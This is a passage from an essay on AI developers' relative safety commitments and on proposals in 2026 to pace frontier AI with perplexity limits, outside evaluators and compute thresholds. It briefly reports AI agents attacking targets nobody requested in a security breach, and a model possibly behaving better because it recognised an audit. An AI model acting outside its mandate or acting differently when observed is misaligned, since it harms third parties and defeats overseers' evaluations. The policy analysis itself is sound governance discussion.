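| Match or exceed, never lower | 80 | About 92 on average |

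Under the second rule, random errors push safeguards up, because a developer that overestimates its rival raises its own standard and keeps it there, while one that underestimates its rival changes nothing. This is good for safety as long as developers can sustain the higher standards, but each mistaken increase adds a permanent burden and gives them more reason to abandon the rule. The rule also only prevents developers from lowering their standards to match a rival's. It can't stop them from rewriting their policies, and it preserves the starting level even if that level is inadequate.

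Anthropic's promise about a competitor's better safeguard works in one direction, like the second rule, though it requires only a significant effort. Its promise about careful competitors requires it to match or exceed them, but does not forbid it from lowering its safeguards when they lower theirs. OpenAI's clause shares some of this weakness. If two developers follow it and each underestimates the other's safeguards, both can believe they are more protective and relax their own.

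Real safeguards are also harder to compare than scores. One developer might protect its weights better while another monitors its models better, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to treat whatever it does well as more important.

### Whether one developer should pause alone

The race model can test Anthropic's argument that a careful developer may make the world less safe by stopping. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and suppose everyone knows that the careful team leads by 0.3. It can cut its precautions by just enough to win, or take every precaution and lose. The chance of disaster depends on the rival:

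| How the rival behaves | Careful team stays in and wins | Careful team takes every precaution and loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners only as much as it must to win | 70% | 30% |
| Always has a safety of 0.1 | 60% | 90% |

The leader's restraint makes the world safer if its rival cuts corners only because of the race. The rival can then win with a safety of almost 0.7, so it has no reason to go lower. If the rival is always careless, Anthropic's argument is correct, because the careful team can win with a safety of almost 0.4, and the winner's safety is only 0.1 if the careful team drops out.

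The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether rivals would become more careful if the pressure eased. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) contains some evidence that they might. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach, a security incident, had forced the company to pause its training. He later suggested developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, called for coordination to slow the race. But a company that pauses after an alarming incident won't necessarily pause because a competitor has.

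A pause could also serve as a warning to governments and rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His fallback, like Anthropic's policy, depends on a competitor. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

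In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want developers to slow down, and proposes laws that would apply to all of them, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

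Anthropic has taken one step of this kind on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the number he uses in his example, the delays would add up to only 12 weeks. Anthropic describes the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, so its value may depend more on whether other developers copy it than on the delay itself.

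### The race to the top

Amodei mainly hopes that developers will copy each other's good practices. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), described a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. In this race, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes others to adopt it. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

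Recruitment is his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one participant's account, and the example doesn't name the practices or the companies.

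Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them in order to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts recruits. Candidates and customers can also reward only what they can see. A published safety report may attract them, but careful monitoring inside a company is harder for them to judge.

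The larger objection is that leading on safety gives a company a reason to lead on capability too. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in front, because it has the most influence, but that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence. Because Amodei says a company can still influence others from behind, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the extra speed.

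The net effect depends on whether safeguards improve faster than competition shortens the time to prepare. If a leading developer's example improves everyone's safeguards by 10% but the extra competition leaves them with half as much time to prepare, the improvement may not make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured either effect. Imitation can also spread weaker practices, and the reviewers at GovAI fear that Anthropic's conditional promises will have this effect.

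Even if a race to the top succeeds, it shows only which developer is the most careful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks the problems may go well beyond what Anthropic's methods can solve. If so, matching the leader would not make anyone safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he has more reason to be satisfied if other developers follow Anthropic's example.

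## What a fixed reference must do to stabilise a loop

If the most careful AI developer is not careful enough, its rivals gain little by matching it. Judging whether it is careful enough requires a standard from outside the race. But a fixed reference can still be useless. For example, the two booksellers could have tied their prices to the book's page count, which never changes but is a poor guide to its value.

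To hold a loop at a useful level, a reference has to meet five requirements:

- The agents cannot move it by responding to one another.
- It carries enough weight in their decisions.
- It measures what people actually want.
- It stays accurate once people have a reason to manipulate it.
- Somebody reads it in time to act.

### Why each requirement matters

Suppose a town sets its speed limit at the speed that 85% of drivers stay below, and reviews it every few years. If that speed is always 5% above the posted limit, a limit of 30 mph becomes 31.5 mph at the next review and 38 mph after five reviews. The limit looks fixed to each driver, but the drivers' combined speeds raise it at every review. A limit based on the distance a car needs to stop would not rise with drivers' speeds.

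A reference can also move partway with the agents. Suppose each agent puts weight *w* on the reference and 1 − *w* on matching the others, and the reference rises by *m* whenever every agent rises by 1. The loop gain is then 1 − *w*(1 − *m*). If *m* is 1, the gain is 1 whatever the weight, so the reference does nothing to stop drift.

The booksellers needed a weight of about 11% on cost to stop their prices from running away. A smaller weight is enough to control drift. The neighbours who only copied each other's room temperature typically drifted 10°C in 10,000 copies. If each puts a weight of 1% on a fixed 20°C, the typical distance from 20°C levels off at about 0.7°C, or about 0.2°C with a weight of 10%. Only the reference's effect on decisions counts, so a safety test that never delays a release has a weight of zero, however prominent it is in a company's policy.

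Giving a bad reference more weight cannot correct it. If the neighbours rely on a faulty thermometer that shows 20°C when the room is at 25°C, both rooms settle at 25°C whether the weight is 1% or 50%, though they get there sooner with the larger weight.

A measure can also be accurate until somebody benefits from changing it. If 80 of a school's 100 pupils pass an exam, the school can raise its pass rate to 89% by not entering ten of the pupils who would fail. Schools that still enter everyone then look worse, so they have a reason to do the same. The danger is greatest when changing the score is much easier than changing what it is supposed to measure.

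The faster the loop moves, the more often somebody needs to read the reference. The booksellers' prices rose by about 27% a round. At one round a day, somebody checking weekly would have found them about five times as high as at the previous check, and somebody checking monthly would have found them more than 1,000 times as high.

Acting on old readings can itself cause swings. Suppose a heating system corrects the temperature at an hourly rate of *k* times its gap from the target, but its thermometer readings are *τ* hours old. The swings die out only if *kτ* is below π/2, so with readings two hours old, *k* must stay below about 0.79. Older readings require weaker corrections, which may not be enough to stop a fast runaway.

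### Four questions to ask about a relative goal

These questions help to find out whether a relative goal needs a fixed reference:

- *Would anyone's result change if everyone shifted equally?* Suppose a health service ranks hospitals by their infection rates. If every rate doubles, the ranking stays the same. A target of fewer than one infection per 1,000 patients would reveal the change.
- *What happens if everyone else stands still?* Two radio stations each try to broadcast slightly louder than the other. If one stops changing its volume, the other becomes slightly louder and also stops, so the trouble comes from the loop. If the second station kept getting louder anyway, the fault would be in its own goal.
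- *How large is a nudge after one trip round the loop?* Suppose two universities each raise their fees by £80 when the other raises them by £100. A rise of £100 comes back as £64, so the loop gain is 0.64. The increases die out, but only after the first university's fee has gone up by £278.
- *What would the agent pursue if its rival vanished?* A shop that aims to sell fresher bread than the bakery next door has no standard left if the bakery closes. A shop that sells only bread baked that day still has one. A developer that promises only to match its competitors' safeguards is like the first shop.

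### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In 2026 several people at leading AI companies proposed *pacing* the frontier, which means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Employees called for it in a statement in July. In September Amodei set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
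2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI's growing role in AI research had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

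*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to using outside evaluators across the industry. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Altman that companies also agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices for safety.

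These plans did not specify what quantity a limit should apply to. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

### What perplexity measures

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by giving each possible token a probability. Its *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, so a confident correct prediction gives a low surprisal.

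Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base two, the surprisals are one, two and three bits, and their average is two. This average is the model's *log-perplexity* on the text, also called its *loss*. The *perplexity* is 2², or 4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the total surprisal is also the smallest number of bits that can encode the text using the model's predictions. A model that predicts the text better can therefore compress it into fewer bits.

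Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is about one bit per token, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

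The proposal has advantages as a fixed reference. A company's loss on a frozen text does not depend on its rivals, so if every company's models improved equally, every company's loss would fall, while a win rate would stay at one half. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, Pachocki also argues that loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, is less prone to saturation than ordinary benchmarks, and can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is when some of the risks may arise.

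### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The table shows some of the results. Those for the first two models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

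| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

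At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, the same changes would take about 17 and 28 months. Developers can follow the loss during a training run and stop before it reaches a limit, but reaching the safety milestone in time is harder if only a few months are left.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then saw the gains from its accumulated research all at once around March 2026. If so, part of the steep fall in loss is delayed progress, and the fall could slow once OpenAI has caught up.

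The curve itself is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. The curve also may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

### What a limit on loss would miss

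Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. With a limit of 0.88, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss but scores 12 points less than o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would still let companies make large improvements.

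Another drawback is that loss is easy to make worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that developers could change how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, or train on an objective other than next-token prediction. Such choices can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor could detect more easily.

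Third, a company that couldn't improve its pretrained model because of a limit on pretraining might do something riskier and train a smaller model much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, heavy training strengthens that behaviour.

Kaplan supports this argument with results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

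| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but four models are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Claude Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The comparison also doesn't test the policy in question, which would hold pretraining constant and vary the amount of reinforcement learning.

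By contrast, Pachocki is concerned that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. The two companies are therefore weighing a risk that grows with pretraining against one that grows with reinforcement learning, and neither has shown which is larger.

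Using perplexity alongside other measures would answer some of these objections. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include a capability index. Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one, but companies would have to agree on how to combine them.

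### Comparing one company with another

In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raised a problem with comparing companies by their models' loss per token. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower even if both companies' models predict the text equally well.

Suppose two models read the same code, and each has a total surprisal of 900. The model that splits the code into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90. The one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside the range Pachocki singled out, although it predicts the code no better.

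OpenAI employees quickly replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for token counts was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example the same score. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

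The choice of text is a harder problem, because each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, its model from March 2023. If regulators applied a limit of 0.68 to both companies' published figures, they would have to ban every Claude model on Anthropic's chart while allowing GPT-6.2 Astra.

Using the same text for everyone would remove this absurdity, but a model's loss would still depend on how closely its training data resemble that text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ordinary benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed dataset to compare small models trained on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In their experiments, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If data also matter this much at the frontier,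 two equally able models could have quite different losses on the same code.

These difficulties matter less within one company. Mowshowitz argues that the numbers need not be comparable at first, because changes between models in the same family are the most important thing to track. A company could set itself a limit using its own scale. But the companies would then have to agree which limits on their different scales are equally strict, and each would have a reason to argue for a lenient one.

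### Limiting the work instead of the model

Companies could also use a waiting period to find better training methods and then make a large jump when the limit rises. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in a reply to Davidmanheim and argued that pacing should restrict AI research itself. His first choice is a cap on computing power, and his second is a delay before companies can use new models.

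A cap on computing power needs a definition of the work it covers. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for that definition. Restricting the covered work must slow AI progress substantially, and it must still do so when companies relabel their projects to avoid the cap. Experts must also mostly agree on which activities the definition covers.

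The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can still use computing power for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that matters, and they ignore activities that need little computing power.

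That last choice is reasonable for a cap on computing power, but it doesn't account for gains in efficiency. A good idea may take little computing power to find and still reduce the amount needed for all later training. If training methods become twice as efficient, a company with the same allowance can train as if it had twice as much. Tenobrus, who works at METR, considers perplexity much better than computing power alone because a model's loss already reflects these gains. A cap on all research would at least slow the search for them, whereas a cap on the size of each training run would not.

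Companies can get around a limit on loss by improving models after pretraining, and a fixed cap on computing power allows increasingly capable models as methods improve.

### Who checks, and who has to comply

A company that suspects its rivals of crossing a limit has a reason to cross it too. Verification prevents this only if the companies trust the verifier. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), their essay names no outside verifier.

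Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company and can see what its employees see. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They will also monitor how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

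Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to them, according to 机器之心. The test text has to stay secret so that companies can't train on it, but rivals need to know that everyone faces the same test. Published figures cannot meet both needs, but an evaluator with access to several companies could run all their models on one private text and reveal only the results. Evaluators could also find out about a powerful model before its release, when there is still time to act.

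However, evaluators can only report that a company has crossed a limit, so somebody else has to make the company stop. If the companies themselves decide what happens next, they can agree to move the limit, and it is then no longer a fixed reference for the group. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

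Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leader has a loss of 0.73 and a follower has 0.80 on the same test. If both must stop at 0.70, the follower can catch up. If each may improve by at most 0.02 a quarter, the follower stays 0.07 behind for as long as both improve at that rate. Karpf's suspicion is therefore more plausible for a limit on speed than for a limit on capability. Amodei responds by asking for legislation, which would take the decision away from the companies.

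A national law would still leave out foreign competitors. If American companies waited at a loss of 0.70, a Chinese company with a comparable loss of 0.76 that improved at OpenAI's recent rate would catch up in less than five months. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither could use it to verify what the other is training.

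Stein-Perlman warns that if China stole the methods American companies had developed during a slowdown, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. He also sees no good way yet to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, companies that reached a limit would have no clear rule for when to resume, and would have to either stop indefinitely or abandon the limit. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until everyone had agreed on rules.

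### When a fixed reference is worse than a relative one

A fixed reference can go out of date because it doesn't respond to what agents do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for treating a model as frontier AI. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now says it trained most of its 2026 models with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The unchanged threshold therefore no longer covers every frontier model. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in any single training run.

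Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, but more efficient training could make that obsolete too. A relative threshold, such as one that covers any model scoring within 5% of the best, would keep up without new legislation. Competition between the companies would then move the threshold, which is an acceptable way to decide whom to inspect but a bad way to decide how much risk to allow.

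Lawmakers can also set a fixed reference at the wrong level from the start. Suppose competing for the best record would lead water companies to reduce leaks to 5% of their supply. If a regulator replaces the comparison with a fixed standard of 10%, the companies have a reason to stop there. If it demands 1%, which none of them can achieve, they all fail whether they lose 5% or 15%. Pachocki's range carries a similar risk, since he does not know what abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. A limit there could come too late, or stop companies well before any danger.

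Finally, a fixed standard doesn't allow for events that affect everyone. A hard winter bursts pipes across the country, so well-run water companies miss a target they would normally meet. Suppose the weather shifts every company's leakage by about 3 percentage points from year to year, and each company's own luck shifts it by about 2 points. The table shows the typical error when a regulator judges one company's performance against each reference.

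| Comparison | Formula | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| With a fixed standard | √(3² + 2²) | 3.6 points |
| With one other company | √(2² + 2²) | 2.8 points |
| With the average of nine others | √(2² + 2²/9) | 2.1 points |

In general, comparing a company with *n* similar ones is more accurate when the variance of the shared shock is larger than the variance of individual luck divided by *n*. But if all the companies gradually neglect their pipes, the comparison won't reveal it.

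The regulator can use both references, because weather changes quickly and neglect builds up slowly. It could compare companies with one another each year and hold their ten-year averages to the fixed standard. If weather and luck are independent from year to year, much of their effect cancels out in the average, and the typical error against the fixed standard falls from 3.6 points for a single year to about 1.1 for ten years.
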